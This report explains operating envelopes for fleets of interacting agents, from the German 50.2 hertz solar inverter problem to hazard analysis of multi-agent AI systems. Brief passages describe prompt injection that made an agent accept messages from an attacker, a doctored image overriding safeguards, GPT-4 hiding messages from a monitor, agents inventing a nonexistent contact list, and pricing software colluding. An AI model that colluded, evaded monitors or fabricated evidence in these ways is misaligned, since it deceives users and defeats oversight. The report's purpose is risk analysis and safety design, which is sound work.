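# Defining and certifying operating envelopes for fleets of interacting autonomous agents

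## What an operating envelope is and why limits on each agent are not enough

An operating envelope states the conditions under which an autonomous system may run and how it may behave. A delivery drone's envelope might set a maximum height, a maximum wind speed for flying, and an area the drone may not leave. Limits like these suit a single machine, but they work less well when many drones, vehicles, trading algorithms or AI agents share an airspace, a road, a market or a computer network, because the group can do harm even when every member keeps to its own limits. Writing an envelope for the whole group means finding out how its members affect one another, setting limits on quantities that exist only at the level of the group, and deciding who may approve operation and who may stop it. Engineers and regulators have done parts of this work for aircraft, financial markets and power grids,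 but much of it remains to be done for AI agents.

### The 50.2 hertz rule

A German rule for solar power shows how a sensible limit on one device can become dangerous when many devices follow it. Continental Europe's power grid runs at a frequency of 50 hertz. The frequency rises when generators feed in more power than customers use and falls when they feed in less, and at any moment it is practically the same from Portugal to Poland. An inverter, which feeds a solar panel's current into the grid, can therefore detect an imbalance in the entire system by measuring the frequency at its own terminals. German connection rules of 2005 and 2006 relied on this. They required solar plants on the low-voltage network to switch off immediately at 50.2 hertz, according to Michael Döring of Ecofys, a consultancy that co-wrote the official study of the problem.

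The frequency cut-offs were meant to protect people. When a fault separates a neighbourhood from the main network, local solar panels can keep its wires live, and an unusual frequency is one sign of this separation. *Dispersed Generation Impact on CE Region Security* (2014), a study by ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission system operators, gives this as the reason for the cut-offs. If the panels on one roof disconnect, the grid loses a few kilowatts, too little for anyone to notice.

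Solar power was a negligible part of German supply when the rule came in. By 2012 the country had about 31,000 megawatts of it, and ENTSO-E counted 14,500 megawatts of German solar capacity that would disconnect at 50.2 hertz. The European grid is designed to handle a sudden imbalance of 3,000 megawatts, the output of two nuclear units that share a connection and could fail together. Döring put the worst case at more than four times that figure. Solar plants seldom all run at full power, and ENTSO-E assumes for planning that about 75 per cent of their capacity feeds in at once, or nearly 11,000 of the 14,500 megawatts. A modest surplus of power on a sunny day could therefore have turned within seconds into a shortage far larger than the grid's reserves could cover.

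The inverters had always followed the regulations in force, according to a joint statement by grid operators and the solar industry in VDE/FNN's *Nachrüstung von Solarstromanlagen zur Lösung der 50,2-Hz-Problematik geplant* (2011), a press release from the network forum of the German electrical engineering association. The release also called a rise to 50.2 hertz unlikely and noted that it had never happened in normal operation. It had happened during disturbances, and Döring names the Italian blackout of 2003 and the European grid failure of 2006. ENTSO-E was also more concerned about normal operation. At midday on 4 May 2012 the frequency was around 50.1 hertz with no fault anywhere, and the sudden loss of 2,000 megawatts of demand adds roughly another 0.1 hertz.

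ENTSO-E simulated what would follow. Its model starts at 50.1 hertz in a period of very low demand and removes 2,000 megawatts of load, about what the grid would lose if the cable from France to Britain failed while exporting. The frequency passes 50.2 hertz and the solar plants disconnect. The grid then has too little power, so the frequency falls. Between 49.8 and 49.5 hertz, more groups of small generators reach their lower cut-offs and disconnect, and eventually the grid has to disconnect customers automatically. The simulation assumed that the German and Italian repair programmes were complete. ENTSO-E judged that without them, the first round of customer disconnections might not prevent a collapse.

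The simulations also showed that if no more than 4,500 megawatts of actual output disconnects at 50.2 hertz, the frequency settles just above 49.7 hertz and the cascade stops. The original rule had no such limit. ENTSO-E made 4,500 megawatts the maximum for all of continental Europe and divided it among countries in proportion to the capacity each had at risk before any repairs, so that countries that had acted early would not be penalized. Germany got 3,161 megawatts, France 477 and Slovakia 104.

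Repairing the German fleet meant changing inverters one at a time. The joint initiative of 2011 recommended altering about 315,000 systems with 9 gigawatts of capacity, mostly by updating software or changing a setting, at an estimated cost of 65 to 175 million euros. In late 2012, Döring put the number at about 400,000 systems. The *Systemstabilitätsverordnung* (2012), an ordinance published by the Bundesministerium der Justiz, required network operators to carry out the work in stages by the end of 2014. The preferred remedy is to have the inverter lower its output gradually as the frequency rises. Where that would require a new inverter, the installer instead changes the cut-off to between 50.25 and 51 hertz. These cut-offs must be spread evenly over all the affected capacity in a control area, the territory of one transmission operator. VDE/FNN's *Study on the 50.2Hz Problem* (2011) predicted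 that about two thirds of the retrofit would take this staggered form.

An installer can check that one inverter has its assigned setting, but cannot tell from a single roof whether the settings are spread evenly across the control area. The ordinance therefore requires the transmission operators, who can see the whole area, to supply the values.

By February 2025 the solar industry considered the matter closed. BSW-Solar's *Kein erhöhtes Blackout-Risiko bei viel Sonne* (2025) is a press release from a trade association with an interest in that conclusion, but it describes concrete changes. Newer inverters reduce their output smoothly, and older ones above 10 kilowatts cut out in steps. It also reports that gradual reduction has already steadied the frequency in real incidents.

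### Agents, fleets and two kinds of limit

An agent is a system that chooses and takes actions without a human approving each one. An inverter with one threshold barely qualifies, which makes it a useful minimal case. Self-driving cars, trading algorithms and software built on a large language model clearly qualify. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes software of this last kind as a loop in which the system plans a step, acts through its tools, observes the outcome and repeats.

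A fleet is a set of agents that affect one another or share a resource, whether or not they have the same owner. The German inverters had many unrelated owners, but they were a fleet because the grid's frequency linked them.

An agent limit is one that an inspector can check by looking at a single agent, such as a drone's maximum height or an inverter's cut-off. A fleet limit applies to a quantity of the whole group, such as the number of agents active, their total demand, or how many act at the same moment. The rule that an inverter must switch off at 50.2 hertz was an agent limit, while a cap of 4,500 megawatts on the total that may switch off at that frequency is a fleet limit.

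Limits on each agent can fail even when every agent has good information about the whole system. Each of the inverters measured the state of the entire European grid continuously and accurately, and acted on it, but the rule did not account for how many others would act on the same reading.

### What an envelope for one agent contains

The most developed envelopes for single agents come from road vehicles. An operational design domain, or ODD, is the set of conditions in which a driving system is designed to work. Suppose a manufacturer builds a system for divided motorways, in daylight and dry weather, at up to 90 kilometres an hour. When rain starts, the car is about to leave its ODD, so it must hand control to the driver or bring itself to a safe stop. An ODD can include traffic conditions, so the car may also have to do this in dense traffic. But the ODD treats traffic as part of the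 car's surroundings, like the weather. It doesn't cover how many cars with the same software are on the same stretch of road. If there are two hundred, one shower can push them all out of their ODD at the same time.

For drones, an envelope usually sets bounds on physical state, such as a geofence (a virtual boundary) or a minimum distance from other aircraft. *Cognition Envelopes for Bounded Decision Making in Autonomous UAS Operations* (Alarcón Granadeno, Russell Bernal and colleagues, 2026) argues that these bounds are not enough once a language model makes the decisions, because a physically safe flight can still be a mistake. In the paper's search-and-rescue system, an AI pipeline examines a clue, such as a pair of broken glasses by a path, and proposes where to search next. An independent model then estimates how likely the missing person is to be in that area, a second check estimates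 the cost of the search, and doubtful plans go to a human. This envelope covers the agent's judgement as well as its position, but it still tests only one proposed decision at a time.

*Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (Tuan and Sanyal, 2026) formally defines an operating envelope for office software. The envelope has five components: the actions the agent may take (Π), the subject areas it may reason about (Σ), invariants that must always hold (Φ), regulations that bind its decisions (Γ), and a level of autonomy. The paper's example is an agent that does anti-money-laundering compliance work. The agent may flag a suspicious transaction, file two types of official report and escalate a case to a human, but it may not approve loans or execute trades. Its subject areas are money-laundering law, customer identification and sanctions. One invariant is that it must never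 reveal to a customer that it has filed a suspicious activity report. The relevant US regulations and guidance bind its decisions, and its autonomy level allows it to act within these bounds but requires it to escalate when uncertain.

The test of compliance uses the first four components. Take a record of the agent's run, in which sᵢ is the situation at step i and aᵢ the action it takes there. The run complies if, at every step,

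- aᵢ belongs to Π, so the agent has permission for the action;
- the subject area of sᵢ lies within Σ;
- every invariant in Φ is true of sᵢ;
- every rule in Γ is satisfied by the pair sᵢ and aᵢ.

Each of these lines refers to one situation and one action in one agent's record. The definition is practical because an auditor needs only that record to check them. The autonomy level is also part of the single agent's configuration. Suppose a thousand banks run copies of the compliance agent, and after a news item all the copies file reports on the same kind of transaction within an hour. Every agent's record would pass the audit, but the reports together could leave the authority that has to read them unable to function, and none of the records would show this.

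A fleet limit can be written as an invariant for each agent, such as "never file when the authority's queue exceeds 10,000 reports". The formalism of Tuan and Sanyal would accept it if the situation sᵢ included the length of the queue. That helps, but somebody then has to measure the queue and send the figure to every agent, and no single agent's envelope provides for that work. A thousand agents may also read 9,999 at the same instant and all conclude that they are free to file. The inverters had this kind of invariant, tied to a shared reading, and it was the source of the danger.

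### How agents that each comply can fail together

Sometimes each agent stays within its own limit, but their combined use exceeds what a shared resource can handle. A hospital's booking system may cope with one patient's AI agent checking for appointments every minute but fail when fifty thousand agents do the same.

Abilities can combine, just as quantities can. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves that two agents, each unable to reach a forbidden capability alone, can reach it together. The proof relies on capabilities that require two others at once. For example, if one agent can read customer records but cannot send messages, and another can send messages but cannot read the records, they can leak the data only by working together. The smallest example has three capabilities, one of which requires the other two. Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent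 Safety Cannot Be Verified*, likewise prove that agents which are safe on their own can be unsafe as a group. These theorems show that making each agent safe does not guarantee a safe group, but they do not establish how often such groups are unsafe. An experiment by Jones and colleagues, which Franco and Gershenson cite, suggests that the problem also arises in practice. A combination of language models produced vulnerable code in 43 per cent of trials, against 3 per cent for the models in isolation.

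Agents can also fail together because they have the same model, update or signal in common, which is called a correlated failure. The German inverters shared a number in a regulation. Software agents share more, since many run on the same few models. Tuan and Sanyal describe a screening agent at a Vietnamese bank that missed two matches with a United Nations sanctions list because a faulty rule had dropped the accents from Vietnamese names. Their simulation caught the fault at that bank. If a vendor had sold the same rule to forty banks, a test that tolerates a small rate of misses might have passed all forty copies, and every bank would have missed the same names. A low error rate in each agent is evidence that the fleet is reliable only to the extent that the agents' errors are independent.

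Finally, agents respond to changes that they and other agents caused, and this feedback can make the changes grow. If thousands of inverters switch off, the grid frequency falls; if they all reconnect as soon as it falls, it rises and they switch off again. Trading algorithms that sell because prices are falling can make them fall further, as in the flash crash of 2010. Feedback between language-model agents can occur through ordinary text. *Emergence World* (2026), which describes a platform for running populations of AI agents over long periods, argues that a model that passes a standard evaluation can become harmful among agents that prompt it, persuade it or create incentives that were absent from the evaluation. It calls certification of models in isolation "at best incomplete" and recommends testing them in mixed populations like those they will meet.

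These mechanisms need different remedies. The 50.2 hertz case combined three of them: effects that added up, a shared cause and feedback. ENTSO-E's ceiling of 4,500 megawatts limits the total. Staggered cut-offs break up the shared cause without removing any panels. Neither measure prevents the inverters from switching on and off together, so the ordinance also requires those with staggered cut-offs to wait at least 30 seconds before reconnecting. BSW-Solar reports that newer inverters reconnect only after a minute of stable frequency, then increase their output by 10 per cent of rated power per minute.

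Official guidance on AI has begun to recognise the same mechanisms. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists coordination failures, feedback loops and cascades in its principle on multi-agent stability, as risks that measures aimed at single agents cannot fully capture. It advises those who deploy agents to test for these risks even when each agent has already passed an evaluation. This advice is sound but incomplete, because a test needs a stated limit to test against.

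### What a fleet envelope must contain

A fleet envelope keeps the limits on each agent and adds limits on the fleet as a whole, a way to measure the quantities those limits refer to, a response for when a limit is crossed, and a named party responsible for each of these.

Europe's grid operators could measure frequency accurately, but their instruments could not show how many generators would disconnect at 50.2 hertz. To find out, ENTSO-E used a questionnaire that covered 17 countries and more than 99 per cent of wind and solar capacity, and it admitted that it had not checked all the answers with the local network companies. Both kinds of information are harder to get for AI agents. They have no shared measurement like grid frequency that reflects the state of the whole fleet, and an owner cannot look up a language model's likely reaction to a signal as they could a generator's disconnection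 setting.

One response is a throttle, which caps how fast an agent or a group may act. Another is a circuit breaker, which starts an automatic pause when a measured quantity crosses a set threshold. A third is a fallback state, which is what an agent does when it must leave normal operation, such as landing, pulling over or suspending a task. The inverters' fallback state was to switch off, which was safe for any single inverter but not for many at once, so fallbacks need a fleet limit of their own. Other responses act on the agents' surroundings. The Swiss grid operator Swissgrid describes an emergency procedure in which the network operators buy extra reserve power on behalf of partners whose plants do not yet conform, in proportion to the risk each contributes. The reserve covers the risk from those plants, and the procedure gives the partners a reason to make them conform.

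Someone must then have the authority to do all this, including to agents that belong to others. German law provided that authority. Döring explains that transmission operators supplied the settings, distribution operators sent the electricians, and an owner who refused to cooperate could lose the subsidised price for solar power. Authority was weaker elsewhere. In January 2015, grid operators were still urging national authorities to start retrofits, in ENTSO-E's *Dispersed generation and security of supply in the region of continental Europe*.

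The extent to which AI agents can have such a responsible party depends on where they run. Reid and colleagues distinguish systems in which one organisation governs every agent, systems in which several organisations accept common rules, and open environments with no central authority. A company that runs all its own agents can already write a complete fleet envelope. On the open internet there may be nobody to act as the responsible party, and an envelope without one only describes what would be safe.

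The first step is to find the interactions between agents, because a quantity has to be identified before anyone can limit it. The next steps are to set the limits and then the responses, whose thresholds depend on those limits. The limits and responses can then be tested. The results can support a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Based on the safety case, a body with the authority to do so can grant a certificate that states the envelope, the evidence and the events that end the approval. Review continues for as long as the fleet runs. *A Reference Architecture for Autonomous Networks* (Sifakis, Li and colleagues, 2025) treats validating a whole system, with a changing number of agents, as a problem comparable in importance to designing the agents themselves.

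Germany took these steps in a different order. It approved the device in 2005, began joint work on the interaction in 2010 and finished writing the remedy into law in 2012. By then the fleet had hundreds of thousands of members. When ENTSO-E repeated its inventory in 2014, it found more plants with similar cut-offs. These were small hydroelectric, thermal and cogeneration plants, which its earlier figures for solar and wind had left out.

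## Finding the interactions an envelope must cover

### Drawing the boundary of the fleet

The boundary of a fleet should follow how agents affect one another, whatever kind of machine they are, as the plants missing from ENTSO-E's first inventory show. Under a usable test from Reid and colleagues' 2026 report, agents belong to one system if they can affect each other's actions or knowledge. The test also includes things that are not agents, such as a shared file or a price feed, when a change in them would alter what the agents do.

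The search for interactions can start with which agents message each other, but it must also cover indirect interactions, such as those through shared files. Reid and colleagues describe a case from AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a group chat and a file system. In mid-2025, four of these agents were organising an event when one of them, OpenAI's o3, referred to a nonexistent list of 93 contacts. Claude Sonnet looked for the list and created an empty file with "Mailing-List-Export-93" in its name. Every agent that later came across the file took it as proof that the list was real. They searched for four days, each spending more than eight hours, while humans told them repeatedly that there was no list. A diagram of messages would have left out the file that sustained their belief.

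Shared resources are whatever the agents use up or crowd. Reid and colleagues give the example of a pool of credits, refilled once a day, for an outside software service. Each agent has a reason to spend credits whenever that helps its own task but no reason to save them, so the pool runs out and every task stalls. For each resource, the list should record the capacity, who draws on it and how fast it recovers.

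Shared models and suppliers are harder to see, because they can make two agents fail together even if the agents never communicate. Kim and colleagues, cited by Reid and colleagues, tested more than 350 language models and found that when two of them both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time. Agents bought from two vendors are therefore less independent than they appear. The inventory needs to list each agent's model, model version and main data feeds. A company can look these up for its own agents, but an agreement between the companies would have to require the others to disclose theirs.

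Outside agents can join without the owner doing anything. A customer service agent built to talk to people may already be talking to a customer's AI assistant. New connections can also appear while a system is running. Researchers at Zenity Labs, a security company, used planted instructions to make an agent set up a new chat connection and accept messages from an attacker-controlled bot.

Following every influence outward would bring most of the internet inside the boundary, so a workable rule is to leave out anything that could not plausibly change enough to use up much of the safety margin on any fleet quantity. A buyer that places a thousandth of a market's orders can be left out, but five hundred such buyers running the same software cannot, because one update could change half the market's orders. Whatever is left out becomes a written assumption. Agents and links change during deployment,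 so the boundary also needs a date and a list of events that require reviewing it, such as a new model version, tool or supplier.

### Three kinds of failure and seven conditions that favour them

Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, sort failures by the agents' goals and whether the agents are meant to cooperate. Miscoordination is a failure to cooperate among agents with the same goal, and conflict is a failure to cooperate among agents whose goals differ but overlap. Collusion is cooperation among agents that ought to compete.

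A small driving experiment illustrates miscoordination. The researchers trained one copy of GPT-3.5 on the American convention of pulling over to the right for an emergency vehicle, and another on an Indian convention of pulling over to the left. A vision model described each road scene, and the two copies chose their actions. Copies without this training failed to clear a path in 2 of 40 simulations, while the trained pair failed in 31 of 40. Forty runs with an old model cannot give a failure rate for real traffic, but they show how two drivers can block an emergency vehicle when each correctly follows a different convention. The useful measure is the share of encounters in which vehicles fail to clear a path, calculated separately for each pairing of driving systems, because an average over all traffic could hide one bad pairing.

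Conflict here means any outcome that the agents could have improved for at least one of them without making another worse off. Hammond and colleagues imagine an AI assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can decide later. If many assistants do this, restaurants turn people away and then sit half empty. No single booking looks wrong, but the ratio of tables reserved to tables used would show the problem within days.

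The best evidence of collusion comes from German petrol stations, which in 2017 began adopting pricing software that used past prices, the weather and data on competitors. Hammond and colleagues cite Assad and colleagues' finding that adoption raised margins over the wholesale price by 28 per cent in markets with two sellers, and by 9 per cent across all markets with competition. Reid and colleagues cite Assad's group for a rise of roughly 36 per cent in markets with two or three sellers. The size of the effect is uncertain, though Hammond's and Reid's groups both interpret it as collusion. The programs had no channel for communicating with one another, so a search for suspicious messages would have found nothing. Researchers found the evidence by comparing margins across markets.

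Hammond and colleagues describe seven risk factors that can lead to any of these failures. The examples in the table are theirs. The quantities are candidates that an overseer would have to try out.

| Risk factor | Example | Group quantity that could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Information asymmetries: some agents know things that others do not | A trading agent trained for profit learned to manipulate a financial benchmark and misled other traders | Gap between the benchmark and prices in trades that do not feed into it |
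| Network effects: a small change in members or links alters the whole group | GPT-3.5 rewrote 100 news articles repeatedly, and its correct answers about their content fell from about 96 per cent to under 60 per cent by the eighth rewrite | Accuracy after each handoff |
| Selection pressures: training and user choice favour some behaviours | An agent trained among others with partly different goals learned to manipulate them through a shared channel | Average loss to agents that act on a message, compared between versions |
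| Destabilising dynamics: agents adapt to one another and the changes run away | In 2011 two pricing programs on Amazon reacted to each other until both were asking $24 million for a biology textbook | Size of each price change relative to the one before |
| Commitment and trust: agents cannot make believable promises, or make ones that nobody can undo | In 2003 an automated US missile defence system shot down a British plane after its operators let a one-minute chance to override it pass | Time left to cancel an action, against the time a person needs to judge it |
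| Emergent agency: the group has abilities or goals that no member has | Separate tools for planning research, predicting the properties of molecules and making chemicals could together design dangerous compounds | Number of tasks that the group can complete and no member can |
| Multi-agent security: groups give attackers new routes | In a simulated network of up to a million agents, one doctored image spread instructions that overrode the agents' safeguards | How many further agents each compromised agent compromises |

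The evidence for the rows is uneven. The textbook and missile examples really happened, several rows rest on laboratory studies, and the chemistry example is a projection. Hammond and colleagues acknowledge that emergent agency is the only factor for which they have no case study, and that discussion of emergent agency among advanced agents is "necessarily quite speculative".

### Loops, cycles, chaos and sudden shifts

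Destabilising dynamics can depend on the number of agents even when every agent stays the same. Suppose that whenever a market price moves by one unit, each agent's reaction pushes it a further *k* units in the same direction. With *N* agents, the combined reaction is *g* = *Nk*. The agents then react to that movement, which adds *g*², then *g*³, and so on. The movements shrink if *g* is below 1, and the total comes to 1/(1 − *g*) times the original, but if *g* is above 1, each movement is larger than the last.

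Suppose *k* is 0.001, which is far too small to notice when testing one agent. With 500 agents, *g* is 0.5 and the market doubles the original movement before settling. With 900 agents, the market multiplies it by ten. With 1,001 agents, the price keeps moving until something outside the loop stops it. This is a feedback loop. The change in behaviour at 1,000 agents is a simple example of a phase transition, in which a small change in conditions abruptly changes how the whole group behaves.

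In the same model, recovery from a disturbance slows as the market nears the threshold. Each round of reactions multiplies the disturbance by *g*, so the disturbance halves in one round with 500 agents, about seven with 900 and about 69 with 990. An overseer can therefore detect the approaching threshold without knowing *k*, by measuring how long the market takes to settle after ordinary shocks. Real agents react less evenly. Some respond only to large movements, and some push against the trend and calm the market, so a slow recovery is a reason to investigate, but a quick one doesn't guarantee that the market is stable.

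Cycles occur when the group keeps overshooting. Reid and colleagues describe shopping agents that all switch to the cheapest energy supplier. The surge in demand leads that supplier to raise its price, so the agents all move to the next one, which also raises its price. The average price over a month could look normal even though each supplier in turn was overwhelmed and then deserted. The share of customers who switch within the same hour would reveal the pattern. Q-learning, a standard learning method, settles on the best policy under modest conditions when one agent uses it alone, but Hammond and colleagues note that it can cycle when several agents learn at once. They also cite work on advertising auctions designed to make honest bidding the best strategy, where automated bidders may never settle on honest bids.

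In a chaotic system, tiny differences at the start lead to very different results later, even though every step follows fixed rules. Theoretical work suggests that chaos becomes the norm in some kinds of learning as the number of agents grows, but Hammond and colleagues knew of no case in the leading AI systems of early 2025. If a fleet did behave chaotically, nobody could predict its path for long, although it might still be possible to establish the range within which the path stays. A single successful trial would then be very weak evidence, because a second trial from almost the same starting point could end very differently.

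### What experiments with groups of agents have measured

*Magentic Marketplace* (2025), by Bansal, Hua and colleagues, most of whom work at Microsoft, reports the most detailed market experiment. Each customer in the simulated market has an AI assistant, and each business has an AI agent. In the larger version, 100 customers look for a meal or a building contractor among 300 businesses. The assistants can search, send messages and pay, and the business agents can answer and make proposals. The researchers ran each experiment five times, with models including GPT-5, GPT-4.1, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

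They scored each purchase as the value of the met need minus the price paid, and set that value at twice the average price of the items the customer wanted. A need counts as met only if the purchase satisfies every requirement. For example, if a customer wants a dish that costs $11 on average, at a restaurant with live music, meeting that need is worth $22. An assistant that buys the dish for $10 at a restaurant with live music scores $12, while one that pays $10 at a restaurant without it scores -$10. The sum of these scores is the total welfare of all customers.

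When the market showed each assistant the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the highest possible total welfare. With an ordinary keyword search, the commercial models still did better than choosing the cheapest restaurant with the right menu. However, in the restaurant market, showing assistants a hundred results instead of three cut total welfare by 4.3 per cent for GPT-4o, 44 per cent for GPT-5 (on its minimal reasoning setting) and 65.4 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses however many they saw. All of them strongly favoured the first proposal to arrive, which gave response speed a 10- to 30-fold advantage over quality.

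The experiment shows that the length of a search page, a property of the market rather than of any agent, can determine how well the agents perform. A regulator who approves a shopping agent based on tests with three results should therefore not extend that approval to a portal that shows a hundred. The experiment also suggests tracking the share of a fleet's sales that goes to whoever answers first, which is easy to collect. Its percentages do not carry over to deployed fleets, because Bansal and colleagues invented the customers and businesses and used models that newer ones have since replaced. None of their four research questions concerns how prices or agents change over repeated trading, so the results do not cover feedback loops.

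Other experiments test teams that work on one task for one owner. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) compares 260 configurations on six benchmarks, using models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Tools, prompts and computing budget stay the same, while the organisation varies between a single agent, several independent agents, a team with a central coordinator, a team without one, and a hybrid. More capable models did better on average under every form of organisation, but coordination that did not suit the task reduced performance. A certificate that names only the model would therefore omit how the agents are organised, which also affects performance. However, the benchmarks measure task success, and a team can succeed at its task while harming people outside it.

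The number of agents also matters. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) counted the tokens, or units of text, consumed by teams of agents building web applications. Consumption per agent fell as the team grew to about eight agents and then rose, while total consumption kept climbing. The figure of eight is specific to those tasks and that way of organising the work, and token counts measure resource use, not danger. The result is still a reason not to extrapolate from small teams, because anyone who had tested only teams of two, four and six would have predicted that consumption per agent would keep falling.

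For agents that share a scarce resource, the main evidence is older. Hammond and colleagues report that Piatti and colleagues (2024) had 15 language models fish a common lake, graze a common pasture and manage industrial pollution. Even the best model prevented collapse in only 54 per cent of cases. Vallinder and Hughes (2024) had groups of agents play a game of giving over several generations, in which later agents could inherit successful strategies. Claude groups cooperated 80 to 90 per cent of the time, while GPT-4 groups started at around 70 per cent and declined. The model rankings are now out of date, but the experimental design is still useful because a test of individual agents would not have shown the decline across generations.

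Neither experiments nor field records so far show how often deployed fleets fail. Reid and colleagues consulted companies in mid-2026 and found that few deliberately connect agents to one another. They also point out that public databases of AI incidents record a harm only after it becomes public, so outsiders seldom learn of failures that a company catches internally.

### Hazard analysis for interactions

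A hazard analysis is an organised search for the ways a particular system could cause harm. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, set out a method for an organisation that controls all its own agents. The analyst first matches the system to the nearest of four patterns:

- a single agent;
- a coordinator that hands tasks to specialists;
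- a swarm that works on one problem without a leader;
- a set of agents with separate standing jobs, such as one each for personnel, finance and IT.

The interaction pattern indicates which of six failure modes deserve most attention. Errors can cascade from agent to agent, messages can be lost or misdirected, agents built on similar models can fail on the same input, and agents can talk one another into a false consensus. They can also misjudge what other agents know or intend, or pursue their own tasks at the expense of the group. A swarm is especially prone to false consensus, while agents with separate jobs are more likely to clash over shared resources.

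In one of their examples, an error spreads through a manufacturer's supply chain. A forecasting agent that is good at complex market analysis reads sales of 10,500 units on a bar chart as 105,000. The purchasing agent relies on the forecast, orders materials for 105,000 units and pays extra for fast delivery.

The 2026 report extends the method to agents from different organisations, and the controls it offers depend on how much governance those organisations share. Reid and colleagues now trace a causal chain from risk factors (conditions that make failure more likely) to failure modes (specific ways of failing) to consequences (the harm that follows). Prevention controls act before the failure, and recovery controls act once it has begun. Other activities check that the controls work, and all of this depends on foundations such as logs and agent identities.

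For the misread chart, the chain starts with two risk factors: agents accept each other's output without question, and nobody checks the result against the original task. The failure mode is a cascade, and the consequence is a warehouse full of unwanted material. Replacing free text with a structured form, one of the report's preferred controls, would not have helped much, since a form would accept either 105,000 or 10,500. A second model from a different family could have read the chart independently. A range check against last year's sales would have flagged the number, and a cancellation period would have let someone undo the order. A tester could check whether these controls work by inserting a false figure and seeing how far it spreads.

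Reid and colleagues describe their catalogue as a selection. Before an entry in such an analysis can go into an envelope, someone also has to find a quantity that would reveal the failure it describes.

### Purchasing agents on a supplier portal

Reid and colleagues report that AI agents from the company Pactum already negotiate with suppliers on behalf of Walmart, though humans still negotiate for the suppliers. Suppose that ten manufacturers let their AI agents order parts through one portal, where the suppliers also use agents.

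The boundary includes the buyers' agents, the suppliers' agents, and the portal's search and messaging functions. It also includes the suppliers' stock, the models behind the agents, and a market forecast that seven of the ten manufacturers subscribe to. The forecast provider has no account on the portal, so it would be missing from any list of the portal's users.

Suppose each manufacturer normally buys 1,000 bearings a month and allows its agent to order up to 2,000. The suppliers can deliver 12,000 in total. The forecast predicts a shortage, and the seven subscribers' agents each order 2,000 within the hour. With the usual 3,000 from the other buyers, demand reaches 17,000. Prices jump, and the remaining three agents take this as a sign of shortage and double their orders. Orders now total 20,000, although every agent has kept to its limit. The risk factors are a shared signal and a shared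 market, and the failure is a feedback loop. It would show up in the total ordered in the past hour as a share of deliverable stock, which the portal operator must measure because each manufacturer sees only its own orders.

The same analysis can reveal less obvious problems. A supplier's agent may take "delivery date" to mean the date of dispatch, while a buyer's agent takes it to mean the date of arrival. The rate of disputed orders for each pair of companies would reveal this mismatch. If the buyers' agents behave like those in Bansal and colleagues' study, suppliers will compete on speed of reply, and the share of orders that goes to the first answer will rise. If the suppliers' agents learn to match one another's price increases, their margins will drift upwards, as margins did at the petrol stations. The portal already holds much of the data needed to detect these problems, although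 calculating margins also requires figures on the suppliers' costs.

### Failures that nobody listed

Critics can object that looking for interactions in advance is misguided, because emergent failures are by nature the ones nobody foresees. Reid and colleagues concede much of this. They write that conventional risk management expects a full list of a system's activities before approval, while the possible activities of a general-purpose agent are "not enumerable". They add that many systems never get past the experimental stage because risk assessors will not approve behaviour they cannot characterise. Interaction makes the problem worse, since the number of possible states grows combinatorially with the number of agents.

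An overseer can still detect a failure without having predicted its cause. A power grid's automatic defences respond to a fall in frequency in the same way whether a cable, a power station or a million inverters caused it. On the portal, orders that far exceed what the factories use are a warning sign even if nobody thought of the shared forecast. In AI Village, counting the hours spent on a task without any new result would have exposed the search for a list that one of the agents had invented, though no one would have included that failure in a hazard analysis.

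This works best for quantities close to the harm, such as stock, margins, waiting times and failed deliveries, which reflect many more causes than a count of messages does. It also requires a record of normal behaviour, because agents often act together for good reasons, as when every town orders road salt before a frost.

Some failures will still escape. Two agents can combine harmless pieces of information into a breach of someone's privacy without changing any total. Hammond and colleagues cite an experiment in which GPT-4 passed hidden messages to another model 26 per cent of the time despite an equally capable monitor. Reid and colleagues warn that agents under pressure from monitoring may learn to evade it.

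A more basic limit is that measurement reveals a failure only after it has begun. Measuring grid frequency, for instance, gave operators no warning of the 50.2 hertz cut-offs. For AI agents, that warning has to come from the inventory of shared settings, models and suppliers. The inventory cannot reveal every failure, but operators can use it to find a common trigger while the fleet is still running normally. Changing a setting then is easier than stopping a cascade later.

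## Setting limits for the fleet and dividing them among agents

Once an inventory lists the quantities that matter, someone has to set a numerical limit for each and turn it into rules that individual agents can follow.

### The fleet envelope as a set of joint states

Let *x*ᵢ stand for what agent *i* is doing at a given moment, such as the number of requests it sends per minute. For a fleet of *n* agents, the list (*x*₁, *x*₂, …, *x*ₙ) is the joint state. The fleet envelope *F* is the set of joint states the fleet is allowed to be in. If a service can handle 6,000 requests a minute, *F* contains every joint state whose entries add up to 6,000 or less.

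An agent limit *A*ᵢ is the set of values that agent *i* may take. Agents that do not consult one another can produce any combination of permitted values, so the agent limits are sound only if every such combination lies inside *F*:

*A*₁ × *A*₂ × … × *A*ₙ ⊆ *F*

With two agents, *F* is a region in the plane, and the agents' limits form a rectangle that must fit inside it. The part of the region outside the rectangle is capacity that the fleet could use safely but is not allowed to use.

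It is tempting to check only the corner of the rectangle where every agent is at its maximum. That works for requests to a service, because fewer requests are always safer. Liu and Braslavsky (2022), in *Robust Dynamic Operating Envelopes for DER Integration in Unbalanced Distribution Networks*, give an example where it fails. Their subject is the dynamic operating envelope, a limit on the power a household may send to or draw from the grid, which the local grid company recalculates as conditions change. Two households export *e*₁ and *e*₂ kilowatts, and the network is safe only if, among other conditions,

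- *e*₁ + *e*₂ ≤ 8, and
- 3*e*₁ − *e*₂ ≤ 8.

A calculation that maximises total exports gives each household a limit of 4 kilowatts. When both export 4 kilowatts, both conditions hold. But if the second household switches on its oven and stops exporting, 3*e*₁ − *e*₂ rises to 12, which puts the network outside its envelope even though both households have obeyed their limits.

The same inequalities show how to make the division safe. The first household has to be safe even when the second exports nothing, so its limit can be at most 8/3, or about 2.7 kilowatts. The second can then have 5.3 kilowatts, and the total is still 8. If the two limits must be equal, both are 2.7 and the total drops by a third, to 5.3.

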